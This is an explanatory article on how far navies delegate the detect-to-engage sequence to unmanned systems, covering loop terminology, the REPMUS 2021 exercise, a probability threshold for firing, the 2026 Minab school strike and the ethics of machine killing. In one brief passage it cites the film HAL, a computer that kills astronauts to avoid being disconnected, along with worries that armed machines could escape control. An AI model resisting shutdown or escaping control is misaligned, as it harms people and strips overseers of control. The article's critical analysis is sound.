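# Detect-to-engage operations by unmanned systems: how far commanders can trust machines beyond surveillance

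## The steps from detection to engagement

The *detect-to-engage sequence* is the series of steps a warship's crew follows from first sensing a contact to firing on it and assessing the result. The sequence is older than computers and is much the same whether the contact is an aircraft, a submarine or a speedboat.

Navies now operate uncrewed boats, submersibles and aircraft, mostly for the early steps of searching, watching and reporting, which the military calls *intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance* (ISR). Some of these craft can also carry weapons, and officers and engineers disagree about how many of the later steps a machine should complete without a person's approval.

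### The sequence on a crewed warship

A frigate might be patrolling a busy strait at night when a small, fast boat comes out from behind an island. The crew does most of the work from detection to engagement in a compartment full of screens, which the US Navy calls the combat information centre and the Royal Navy calls the operations room. Navies divide this work differently and their lists of steps vary in length, so the sequence described here is the usual pattern and not a rule.

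*Search* starts with an area to watch and a plan for which sensors to run. The captain and watch officers set the plan, and operators at consoles run the radar, sonar, cameras and the receivers that pick up other ships' transmissions. The sensors produce raw signal, much of which is echoes from waves and rain.

*Detection* turns raw signal into a contact, an indication that something is there on a particular bearing and perhaps at a particular range. A radar processor does this by comparing each echo with a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps waves from showing up as boats but also hides small wooden boats. The operator sorts out the doubtful cases.

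*Tracking* links successive detections of what seems to be the same object to calculate its course, speed and predicted position. Computers have done most of this for decades. People step in when, for example, two boats cross paths and the software swaps their tracks.

*Classification* uses the track and any other sensor data (size, silhouette, heat, radar emissions) to identify the object's type, such as fishing boat, ferry or missile boat. Operators do this by eye and from experience. Software that does it is called *automatic target recognition*.

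*Identification*, the step people most often confuse with classification, establishes whose boat it is and what it is there to do. The boat's type isn't enough to settle this, since two navies may sail the same design and a fishing boat can carry explosives. The crew therefore also considers answers to radio calls, intelligence reports, the boat's behaviour and the position signal that many ships broadcast (and can falsify). An operator typically proposes a label, such as friendly, neutral or hostile, and a more senior officer accepts it. If the frigate may have to fire, someone must also judge whether the evidence amounts to *positive identification*, the standard of certainty that a contact is a lawful target.

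Next, somebody must *decide and authorise*, using the label, the picture of who else is nearby, and the *rules of engagement*, which are a command's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. The result is an order, often to wait, to warn or to turn away. This authority belongs to the captain, but delegating it to another person within limits is already normal. On US warships, the captain can hand part of it to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre, and standing orders set the limits.

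The crew then *assigns a weapon*, using the order, the track and the list of loaded weapons to pair a weapon with the target and calculate where to aim. Software commonly proposes the pairing, and a weapons officer or operator accepts it. An operator then *fires* the weapon on command. The operator can steer some missiles away until the last seconds, but can't call back a gun shell. Finally, the crew *assesses* the result by turning the sensors back on the target. A miss and an unclear result call for different next moves, but both send the crew back to an earlier step.

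Each step largely accepts the output of the one before it, so a missile will fly just as accurately toward a ferry that someone has mislabelled as a missile boat.

The terms vary a little with the kind of warfare. *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems* (Stefany, Kilby and Smith, 2021), testimony given to a congressional subcommittee on behalf of the US Navy and Marine Corps, describes small underwater vehicles that detect, classify, find again and identify sea mines. There "identify" means confirming that an object on the seabed is a mine, without having to determine which side it belongs to.

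### Unmanned does not mean autonomous

"Unmanned" describes where the people are, not what the machine can do by itself. Stack (2019), in *Autonomy & Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, a briefing from the US Office of Naval Research, distinguishes three terms. In an *unmanned* system, the human has been removed or placed elsewhere. An *autonomous* system adapts to the world as it operates, and a *learning* system improves with experience. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a boat steered by joystick from a pier is unmanned but not autonomous, and a crewed destroyer can run highly autonomous software.

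People blur the words, even in official documents. The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) uses "unmanned" on a single page to mean both the physical removal of the human from the platform and a spectrum of autonomy running from remote control upward. George Galdorisi, a retired Navy captain who works at a naval research centre, complained about this habit in *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, written for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. He wrote that most of the Navy's unmanned platforms are still remotely piloted and keep a controller occupied the whole time.

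An uncrewed vessel can still need many people to run it. In *An Examination of Uncrewed Surface Vessels in the RCN*, a staff-college paper by a Canadian naval officer, Tetro (2023) preferred the term "uninhabited" because the people who support such a vessel from elsewhere often outnumber the crew of a comparable crewed one.

### Which loop is the human in?

The most widely used definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The first version, from 2012, centrally defined an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator," as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

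A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects the target and autonomous if the machine does. A missile that steers itself for a hundred kilometres and finds its aim point without help is still semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship it is flying toward. Stack drew the same distinction and added a third category, *human-supervised autonomous*, in which the machine selects the target but a person can step in to limit the damage.

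A looser vocabulary runs alongside this one:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement.
- With a human *on the loop*, the machine proceeds and a person can stop it.
- With a human *out of the loop*, a person can do neither.

These line up roughly with semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The terms are not settled outside the United States, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

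The American wording is also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people use the existing labels interchangeably for any weapon that runs without constant human control. A revised US targeting manual, which Bloomberg reporters described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, makes a different distinction, between systems in which a human *initiates* actions and systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. Initiating an action is not obviously the same as selecting a target or approving a shot.

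The loop terms are also ambiguous because a vessel contains many loops, so saying "there is a human in the loop" is of little use without specifying which step the human is in. When Galdorisi wrote that a controller must be "in the loop", he meant driving the craft and working its sensors. Tetro used "human-on-the-loop" for a merchant-ship project in which software follows a voyage plan and an operator ashore steps in if, for example, a storm lies across the route. Stefany and his co-witnesses testified that people would be in or on the loop while a medium-sized sensor vessel navigated, and in the loop when a larger one used its weapons.

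### Autonomy belongs to a step

For this reason Stack advised his audience to stop trying to measure autonomy and instead write down what the human does and what the machine does. He quoted the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which had concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy "is not useful", and he pointed out that nobody describes a human's job by its level of autonomy. He also argued that autonomy varies along many dimensions, and that there is no sensible way to combine them into one number. For example, it is hard to rank a boat that can cross an ocean alone but can't tell a trawler from a corvette against one that can tell them apart but can't make the crossing alone.

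The Department of the Navy nonetheless published a one-line scale two years later, running from "human operated" to "near-independent autonomy". The scale does less harm than one might expect because several of its examples are tasks, such as an aircraft landing itself on a carrier or a boat carrying out a mission inside a set area, and the accompanying text allows for autonomy in a single subsystem.

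Large American unmanned ships show how much autonomy can vary between steps. Stefany and colleagues testified that by March 2021 the Navy's prototypes had completed more than 3,100 hours of autonomous operations, including work alongside crewed ships. They also promised that the planned large vessel would fire only under the "positive control of a man-in-the-loop". Navigation and weapon release are different steps, and success at one is very weak evidence about the other.

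Machine performance has since moved further along the sequence. Galdorisi describes a demonstration that the US Joint Staff organised in 2025 with three *unmanned surface vessels* (USVs), each carrying cameras, infrared sensors and a marine radar. Software aboard the boats detected, classified and tracked simulated threat vessels, and identified them, in real time. When one boat confirmed a contact of interest, it sent a message over a shared radio network, and all three accelerated into formation to intercept. No person had to approve the manoeuvre, on his account. He reports no shot, though, and he gives no error rates and no description of the other traffic in the area, so the event establishes that the early steps can run without a person and leaves open how often they would go wrong in a crowded strait. (He is also an advocate of the technology, and says himself that one demonstration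 is not enough.)

### REPMUS 2021, step by step

In September 2021, REPMUS, a NATO exercise off Portugal, used unmanned craft at each stage of the sequence, almost to the end. The Portuguese Navy hosts this trial of unmanned maritime systems every year at Tróia. The Royal Navy (2021) reported that more than 900 people and 70 unmanned systems took part that year.

The central event involved three uncrewed systems and an operations centre ashore. A Puma, a small American reconnaissance drone, took off from the US naval transport ship *Carson City*. MADFOX, a fast British experimental USV, carried a small guided missile called the Switchblade 300. The target was a Spanish USV simulating a threat.

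According to AeroVironment (2021), the company that makes both the drone and the missile, military operators used the Puma's camera to positively identify the moving boat. The Puma's data link then passed the boat's location to the missile before launch. Tetro adds that people in the operations centre evaluated the threat and tasked MADFOX to engage. The missile left MADFOX and flew itself to the coordinates. Once the missile's own camera showed the boat, an operator confirmed that it was the right one and committed to the attack. Just before impact, the missile broke off the attack as a planned demonstration of that capability.

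| Step | What happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The Puma flew over the area with its camera | People, through the drone |
| Detect | A possible target appeared in the drone's imagery | Probably people watching the feed |
| Track | The system followed the boat and produced its location | People and machine together |
| Classify and identify | Operators made a positive identification | People |
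| Decide and authorise | The operations centre evaluated the threat and tasked MADFOX | People |
| Assign a weapon | The exercise plan supplied the Switchblade; a data link passed it the coordinates | People beforehand, then machine |
| Fire | The missile flew to the area; an operator confirmed the target and committed | Machine for the flight, a person for the attack |
| Assess | The missile broke off, leaving no hit to examine | Not tested |

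The published accounts disagree about where the people who identified the boat were and how the missile's flight ended. AeroVironment's announcement places them in the operations centre ashore, while Moncourtois (2021), in *AeroVironment Participates in NATO REP(MUS) 21*, also written for the company, places them aboard *Carson City*. Perhaps the ship's team flew the drone and the team ashore judged the pictures, but in both accounts a person made the identification. Tetro writes that the missile "successfully engaged" the target, which a reader would take to mean a hit, and the Royal Navy reports the launch without mentioning how the flight ended. In both company accounts, the missile broke off its attack, and their version is more credible because the company was flying the missile.

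By the American definitions, this was a semi-autonomous engagement with a human in the loop. A human intervened twice, first to pick the target and then to confirm it while the missile was in the air. Commander Antony Crabb, who led the British team, said the event was "commanded, enabled and facilitated using information provided by uncrewed systems". The description is accurate because uncrewed systems provided the information that people used to command the engagement.

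Later in the exercise, MADFOX sat off a beach at night and sent live pictures to the operations centre, where people used them to judge the defences before ordering marines to attack. The same boat had carried the weapon in the earlier event but only provided surveillance in this one, so a label such as "armed drone boat" would have given little information about its role in either.

### Sensor boats and magazine boats

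The US Navy's 2021 plans divided the sequence between two types of unmanned surface vessel. Medium vessels would cover the first steps, spreading radars and other sensor equipment over a wide area. The large vessel would do the firing. The Department of the Navy called it an adjunct magazine, a long-endurance ship of commercial design, built around a missile launcher to add firepower to the crewed fleet. Between detection and firing, people would still identify targets and decide whether to shoot. Stefany and colleagues expected the large vessel to operate alongside crewed warships at first.

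Tetro describes a proposed ratio of one large warship to two small ones, three large unmanned vessels and four medium unmanned vessels. In his example, a fleet of 30 crewed ships grows to 100 by adding 70 uncrewed vessels, 30 of which are floating missile magazines.

In 2025 the Navy moved to merge the two programmes into a single family of vessels, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, which would carry payloads in shipping containers. The steps such a vessel performs depend on its payload, so the same hull could scout with a container of sensors or serve as a magazine with a container of missiles.

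## Why firing is harder to delegate than watching

The software that finds contacts for an unmanned boat's cameras can find them for its missiles too, but navies have been much quicker to hand over the watching. Part of the reason is immature technology. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots*, a 2019 essay urging the US Navy to automate faster, cites a RAND study of 62 possible missions for USVs. Surveillance, mine warfare and search and rescue came out as both suitable and ready for the market. The essay puts offensive surface warfare among the missions that developers had barely touched. (It puts reconnaissance there too, which sits oddly with the RAND result.)

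Time and money can fix the technology's immaturity, but the *asymmetry argument* holds that they won't close the whole gap between trusting a machine to watch and trusting it to fire. Even if a machine identified boats equally well in both jobs, a commander would still have good reason to let it watch but not shoot. People dispute all five of the argument's premises.

### The premises and the objections to them

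One reason firing is harder to delegate than watching is that a strike can't be undone. If an unmanned boat reports a trawler as a missile boat, someone can correct the report an hour later and the trawler's crew may never hear about it, but no correction helps them if the boat has fired. Operators can call off some missiles in flight, as they did at REPMUS. This only moves the last chance to stop the strike from launch to a few seconds before impact, and it only works if the data link holds and someone is looking at the picture.

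Firing is also harder to delegate because no later human check can stop a mistake. The people who classify the contact, identify it and give the order can each catch a detection error. Once the system fires by mistake, the only remaining step is assessment, which takes place after the damage is done.

Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021), in *Algorithms of Armageddon*, argue that the speed of warfare often exceeds the brain's ability to make the right decision, and that tragedies have followed when commanders lacked the right information in time. A person who must approve a shot in four seconds, with the same screen as the machine, may add nothing but delay. That seems right, but it is an objection to bad checks. Galdorisi and Tangredi mostly want better information for the people deciding, which would keep the check and improve it. A stronger objection is that a person can check beforehand, by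 confining the weapon to a patch of sea and an hour when no civilian traffic should be there. This is real human judgement, but it can't account for a trawler that turns up anyway.

Firing is also harder to delegate because mistakes usually do more harm. A wrong report usually wastes fuel and attention, while a wrong shot can kill a fishing crew or bring a neutral country into a war. But some wrong shots do little damage. A mine-clearing vehicle that blows up a rock wastes an explosive charge, and an unmanned boat that sinks another unmanned boat by mistake kills nobody, though the owner may retaliate. Some wrong reports, on the other hand, kill many people, as one did in Iran in 2026.

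Unlike waves and rain, an opponent will deliberately try to fool a boat's sensors. Suppose he learns that a patrol boat's software fires at a certain silhouette moving at a certain speed. He could send a fishing boat built and driven to match, with a camera crew nearby to film the attack, or he could disguise his own missile boat as a ferry. The Naval Institute essay recommends that the US Navy use decoys, digital camouflage and deepfakes to confuse its enemies, and there's no reason to think its enemies won't do the same. Accuracy measured in tests on ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to cases that an opponent has picked because the software gets them wrong, and every boat running the same software will make the same mistakes.

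People also fall for decoys, and more easily when they are frightened. A crew that thinks it is about to die has a strong reason to shoot early, whereas a boat with nobody aboard can wait, come closer and take the first hit. This is probably the best argument for armed unmanned craft, but it supports only craft that hold their fire.

Finally, someone must answer for a death, and a machine can't. The usual response is that the commander who deployed the weapon is responsible. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting manual takes this view, making commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tool they use. So accountability may require a named officer, but not one who approves each shot. Morally, though, an officer who takes the blame for a choice he neither made nor could have foreseen doesn't seem responsible for it.

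### A threshold for acting

Much of this argument comes down to comparing two costs, and a simple rule from decision theory does the comparing. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, given all the available evidence. Let C_wrong be the cost of acting against a contact that turns out not to be hostile, and C_miss the cost of leaving alone one that is. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and holding back carries an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better bet when

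p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong

which rearranges to

**p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)**

The probability threshold depends only on the ratio of the weights given to the two errors. If a wrongful attack weighs 20 times as much as a missed threat, C_wrong is 20, C_miss is 1, and firing needs a probability above 20/21, or 95.2%. If the action is sending a drone with a camera, and a wasted look weighs a twentieth as much as a missed threat, C_wrong is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

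If 21 contacts each sit exactly on the threshold for firing, 20 are hostile, and firing on the other is a mistake that the commander has agreed in advance to risk. If they sit exactly on the threshold for using the camera, 20 of the looks find nothing.

So imagine that a boat's sensors and software put a contact at 70%. That is ample for sending the camera and nowhere near enough for firing. It's the same sensor, the same software and the same contact, so asking whether the sensor is "good enough" has no answer until someone adds what for. (The rule also needs an honest *p*. Of all the contacts that the software scores at 95%, about 95% must really be hostile, which is a demanding test for any classifier in crowded waters.)

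The number 20 is an illustration. It stands for how many missed threats, and so perhaps how many dead sailors, a commander would accept to avoid one wrongful attack. The true number depends on the mission, the waters and the politics. Engineers can estimate *p* from data, but the ratio can't be measured. Setting a boat to fire at 90% confidence implies a ratio of 9 to 1, even if nobody chose it. An officer who approves the confidence setting also approves the ratio, and should probably see the setting written as a ratio.

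Taking the crew off a vessel also changes the ratio. The Naval Institute essay priced Sea Hunter, a large experimental USV, at $23 million, about a twentieth of the price of a littoral combat ship. If 20 to 1 is right for the crewed ship, and losing the unmanned one matters a twentieth as much, the ratio becomes 400 to 1 and the threshold rises to about 99.8%. The one-twentieth figure is generous to the unmanned vessel, since no lives are at stake aboard. On this arithmetic, an unmanned boat has a much weaker case than a frigate for firing to defend itself. The case becomes stronger again if the boat is guarding something with people in it.

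The rule assumes that the shot will work. If the weapon has only an even chance of stopping the threat, the benefit of firing halves and the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%. More importantly, the rule covers only firing and not firing, but a crew can often look again. As long as there is time and another look has little downside, looking again is usually better than firing, even above the threshold.

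### When a report kills

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026).

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, though the Pentagon said the work was still going on. The account below therefore relies on unnamed officials and a United Nations inquiry, and the full report could change it.

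In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described a string of small failures. US intelligence had marked the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site kept its old label and went onto the list of first-day targets. The Jerusalem Post, citing earlier reporting by the New York Times, traces the label to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

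The missiles themselves seem to have worked. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and wasn't hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door. They also found that the United States had failed to verify the target and had acted recklessly. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the experts, US forces were relying on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This differs from the officials' account of a stale label, though both errors could have happened. The US State Department rejects the findings.

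The public evidence doesn't settle whether AI played a part in the failure. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds and helps to prepare target lists. Some expected it to flag out-of-date information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there's no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon's general position, in a statement to Bloomberg that NDTV carried, is that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even by the officials' account, a large part of the failure was human, because people assumed that something else was doing a check.

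Minab is a problem for the asymmetry argument with or without AI, because the error came from the watching. A label was wrong, nobody corrected it, and the strike carried it out. The cost of a wrong report depends on what people do with it and on how hard they look before they act. There was no shortage of people who could have looked. By the newspaper's account, the process traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had used Maven to squeeze hours of work on the target lists into minutes. Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, never reviewed the site. (Nobody knows whether it would have caught the mistake.)

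Even a probability threshold of 95.2%, which sounds strict for one shot, would allow many errors over a large number of targets. If a commander approved 1,000 targets that each only just cleared it, about 48 would be wrong.

For unmanned vessels, the relaxed 4.8% standard therefore applies only if the contact is properly checked between the report and the shot. A scout boat that feeds contacts straight into another boat's target list must meet a standard much closer to the one for firing, even if it carries no weapon. Galdorisi and Tangredi missed this in 2021 when they wrote that Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which Google had withdrawn, had nothing to do with armed unmanned systems. That was true of the vehicles, but five years later software bearing the Maven name was central to the American targeting process.

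The same reasoning suggests using machines to check targets. A building doesn't move, and a second look at the 2018 picture would have taken minutes. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope software will automatically check target lists against public sources such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing whatever it flags. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. When a check like that is wrong, somebody loses a few minutes, so a commander can delegate it with little evidence that it works.

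### When holding fire kills

Holding fire is sometimes fatal, though the asymmetry argument makes it sound like the safe choice. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. Radar had missed the drone, according to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). About 20 minutes before impact, a loudspeaker had announced an "all clear", and the soldiers had taken off their helmets and gone back to work.

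Nobody at Port Shuaiba saw the drone and decided not to shoot, so the case doesn't show whether a machine would have decided better. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that one survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has also complained to Congress that the post had "no dedicated protection" against such drones. If he's right, the post would have had little to fire even if someone had decided faster. The case does illustrate C_miss, and the "all clear" is another example of a report that led to deaths.

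Now suppose the radar does detect the threat, a missile heading for a frigate. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers roughly 300 metres a second, so a crew that first detects it 25 kilometres away has less than a minute and a half to respond. After that, waiting for better evidence amounts to a decision not to fire. The consequences of error have also changed, because a missed threat could sink the ship, while a wrong shot might waste ammunition on a decoy. If the missed threat is four times as bad as the wrong shot, the threshold for firing falls to 20%. This is largely why navies have long let close-in defence guns fire automatically. An airliner passing nearby would raise the threshold again, because a wrong shot could hit it.

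Irreversibility alone can't explain why firing is harder to delegate than watching, because holding fire may also be irreversible. Firing is still harder to delegate when a wrong shot would do much more harm than failing to fire at a real threat, or when there is still time to look again. Most encounters with an unidentified boat meet at least one of these conditions, but an incoming missile may meet neither.

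Advocates of autonomy tend to apply the missile case too broadly. The revised US targeting manual, as quoted by NDTV, suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Naval Institute essay concludes that holding back from autonomy is the greater risk. Speed does make delay more dangerous, but deciding in a millisecond does not improve 70% evidence or raise *p*. The argument from speed works for an incoming missile because the flight path is strong evidence of hostility. A crew has much less to go on when a small boat comes out from behind an island.

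### May a machine decide to kill at all?

The discussion above treats a wrongful death as one harm to weigh against others. Some people think this misses what is wrong with machine killing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and has called them "morally repugnant", NDTV reports. The most common argument for that judgement is that only a person may decide to kill a person. A machine doesn't understand what a life is, or that it is ending one. It can't take pity on someone it has permission to kill. It selects people by classifying them, and nobody considers whether the particular person it kills should die.

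The moral objection to letting machines fire is separate from the objection that they make too many mistakes. The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly because it insisted that the technology isn't *yet* reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A good enough test record would answer that point, though it might not answer Anthropic's other position, that people should make the final decision to use force. Under the moral objection, a machine must not choose to fire even when *p* is 100%, with the contact certainly hostile and the shot certainly lawful.

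The reply is that outcomes matter more than who decides. If a machine would wrongly sink one fishing boat where tired and frightened people would sink three, then insisting on people would kill two more crews, and it's hard to see what those crews would gain from having a person decide. Defenders of the reply add that humans still play a part in the decision, because someone wrote the targeting rules and someone sent the unmanned boat out. Sea mines have also been killing sailors for well over a century without anyone choosing the moment or the victim.

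The reply depends heavily on that "if". To support it, a navy would need error rates for machines and for crews in the same waters, against the same kind of opponent, and no navy seems to have published them. Until one does, the reply shows only that delegation could be right.

Adding a penalty M to the threshold rule for every killing that a machine decides on, rightful or not, helps to locate the disagreement. The threshold becomes (C_wrong + M) / (C_wrong + C_miss). If C_wrong is 20 times C_miss, as before, and M is half of C_miss, the threshold rises from 95.2% to 97.6%. When M equals C_miss, the threshold reaches 100% and the machine never fires.

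An absolute ban on machine killing therefore treats a machine's decision to kill as at least as bad as anything the missed threat would have done, though many people who support a ban would refuse to put numbers on the comparison. This is easy to accept when a person could have made the same decision in time, because the ban then does little harm. It does none when the target is a missile, which has nobody inside. The difficult case is a crewed boat packed with explosives, closing on a ship with 200 people aboard too fast for a person to decide whether to fire. Someone who would still forbid the machine to fire is being consistent, but must accept responsibility for the 200 deaths. Anyone who would let it fire has accepted that preventing enough harm can outweigh the objection to machine killing, and can only argue about how much harm is enough.

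## What was said at maritime unmanned systems conferences

Galdorisi (2016), in *The Rise of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked a conference on Pacific sea power how much autonomy an armed machine should have. He called this arguably the most important question about unmanned systems for the next decade. Officers, engineers and company executives discussed unmanned systems at naval conferences throughout that decade, but by 2026 the officers were mostly talking about other problems.

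### The "dark side" of autonomy

Galdorisi spoke at Maritime Security Challenges 2016 as an employee of a US Navy laboratory, Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific. He approached the question through the cost of staffing unmanned aircraft. The US Air Force estimated that a Predator needed 168 people and the larger Global Hawk needed 300. One Predator could also collect enough video in a day to occupy 19 analysts. The Navy wanted one sailor to control several vehicles, so each vehicle had to do more by itself. Galdorisi used the term "dark side" for what might happen if the Navy pushed this too far.

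He illustrated it with HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that kills astronauts who are planning to disconnect it, though he added that few people expected a real machine to turn on its masters. His better point was about speed. Military officers often describe a fight as a race between two decision cycles, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Even without malfunctioning, a machine that completes this cycle faster than the enemy may also outpace its own commander, who is still working out its last decision when it makes the next one.

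Galdorisi's evidence for the dark side was thin. He cited the film, some newspaper commentary and warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, but no test results and no case of an unmanned weapon going wrong. Part of the trouble is that Galdorisi combined two worries, that armed machines might escape control and that *concern* about this would "derail the promise" of the technology. The second is a worry about acceptance, and a navy could ease it without making any weapon safer. His slides for the talk have a similar emphasis, with one describing the "art" of armed systems as making them employable.

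Two years later he and a colleague at the laboratory, Rachel Volner, presented a longer version at TechNet Asia-Pacific, an AFCEA conference. *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ* (Galdorisi and Volner, 2018) kept the reference to HAL but added a stronger argument. People who operate highly autonomous systems often ask what the machine is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. An officer who hands a decision to a machine is still responsible for the result, and it's hard to see how anyone can meet that responsibility while still asking those questions. Galdorisi and Volner therefore wanted "explainability" to be a basic requirement for every unmanned system.

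They didn't specify what would count as an explanation. If a boat displays "missile boat, 94%", its operator still doesn't know why it reached that conclusion or what would change it. They also worried that operators might stop asking why, like drivers who follow satellite navigation turn by turn. They wrote that the human must remain "the dominant teammate".

### What a designer would have to do

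Both papers compare "the right degree of autonomy" to Goldilocks's porridge, neither too hot nor too cold. The comparison gives designers little guidance, but the requirements that follow are more specific.

To begin with, the machine has to be good at the basics. Galdorisi's slides describe a "hierarchy of tasks" that starts with navigation and communications and ends with weapons release. He drew on Thomas Curtin, a scientist at the University of Washington, who had listed seven competencies for an autonomous vehicle:

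- navigating
- adapting to its surroundings
- picking out stationary objects in clutter
- picking out moving objects from scattered signs
- handling objects
- delivering or retrieving a payload
- trading off several objectives under constraints

In Curtin's experience, designers pursue complicated missions and neglect navigation and communication, and then the mission fails. A vehicle can have every competency on his list and still be far from trustworthy when armed. The two competencies about picking out objects cover detection and some classification, but none covers working out who a boat belongs to or what it is there to do.

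The designer must also reconcile four points of view, which Galdorisi took from a Navy advisory committee. A user wants to know whether the machine can be given a task and left alone. A roboticist asks whether it does the right thing at the right time, a machine-learning specialist whether it can interpret what its sensors pick up, and a cognitive scientist whether it can reason. A boat might satisfy everyone except the user. For example, if it recognises 95% of ships but nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong, the machine-learning specialist may be pleased, but the officer in charge still has to watch it constantly.

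Galdorisi wanted lawyers, ethicists and policymakers involved from the start, because human control is difficult to add afterwards. He also thought that developers spent too much effort on the vehicle and too little on its software.

The requirement most relevant to firing is that the machine first give its operator a list of pros and cons, and that "there must be an operator in the loop". For surveillance, however, Galdorisi was content for a person to be on the loop. His example was the Triton, a large unmanned patrol aircraft, on a 15-hour flight from San Francisco to Tokyo. It could send video only of the ships it passed, rather than hours of mostly empty ocean. It could mark a ship as routine if the ship was in a shipping lane, had filed a voyage plan and was broadcasting its position, and alert the operator if the ship suddenly turned well outside the lane.

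For lethal missions, he imagined an aircraft that had been watching a suspected terrorist. Before authorising a missile, a senior officer would want to know how confident the system was that this was the right person, whether that confidence was based on the suspect's face, voice or behaviour, who else might be hurt, and the consequences of waiting. The aircraft should be ready to provide this information, with percentages.

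Neither example covers the small boat that comes out from behind an island. Odd behaviour is a sensible basis for choosing which ships to inspect by camera, but many ships that behave oddly are harmless. The questions for the missile strike depend on a known individual and a long period of watching, and a crew facing an unknown boat has neither. Galdorisi and Volner reused both examples almost unchanged in 2018, so two papers by Navy staff contain no list of questions for firing on a vessel.

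It's also unclear how firmly the two papers commit to keeping a human in the loop. Both quote Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force but added that under attack at machine speeds "we want to have a machine that can protect us". The 2018 paper says operators "will always be in the loop", but later refers to an operator who might be in the loop, on it or off it. Perhaps the intended position was that a person must approve attacks, while machines may defend a ship against missiles. That would be defensible, but neither paper states it.

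Senior Navy figures then described AI mainly as an aid to human decision-makers. Galdorisi and Volner quote two of them from WEST, an annual naval conference that AFCEA runs with the U.S. Naval Institute. Rear Admiral Dietrich Kuhlmann, the Navy's budget director, wanted AI "to give commanders the edge in combat" rather than to produce autonomous platforms that kill people. James Geurts, the Navy's head of acquisition, predicted that a force that used AI to decide faster than its adversary would "win every time".

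### Does trust come before the weapons?

The discussion moved on to trust at Sea-Air-Space, a large annual exhibition that the US Navy League holds outside Washington. *Panelists* (Adde, 2022) reports on a session there with officers, company executives and a government scientist, Kenneth Plaks of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Plaks stressed that human operators need to trust their machines. He could see a future in which a human on the loop tells a machine, "go take care of that threat and let me know when it's done".

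Plaks's description doesn't quite fit the loop vocabulary. The person selects the target by pointing out the threat, as a human in the loop does, but then just waits to hear that the job is finished, which isn't supervision. This is closest to giving an order to a trusted subordinate. A good subordinate who got close and found a ferry would call back before shooting. Plaks spoke briefly and didn't say whether the machine would do the same. At REPMUS the year before, an operator had looked again through the missile's camera.

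Dave Johnson, vice president of strategy at the defence contractor L3Harris, said, "We need to continue to build trust, putting weapons on unmanned surface vehicles". He said the boats would do what other platforms do "under guidance", and that a campaign of prototypes and experiments would build confidence.

Johnson's proposal to arm boats before trusting them is defensible, though a cautious officer might want trust first. Nobody can learn how an armed boat behaves without arming one, and a firing range with no civilians on it is a good place to start. Still, L3Harris sells unmanned vessels, so each step Johnson proposes is also something for a navy to buy. A record of boats firing under guidance would also provide little evidence of how a boat would perform if it chose its own targets, which Johnson didn't propose.

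Two years later, Rear Admiral James Aiken, who commanded the US 4th Fleet, told the Sea-Air-Space conference that sailors had to learn to trust unmanned systems in the real world, not in a laboratory (Seapower, 2024). He also said that getting the systems to the fleet quickly required less testing and more operations.

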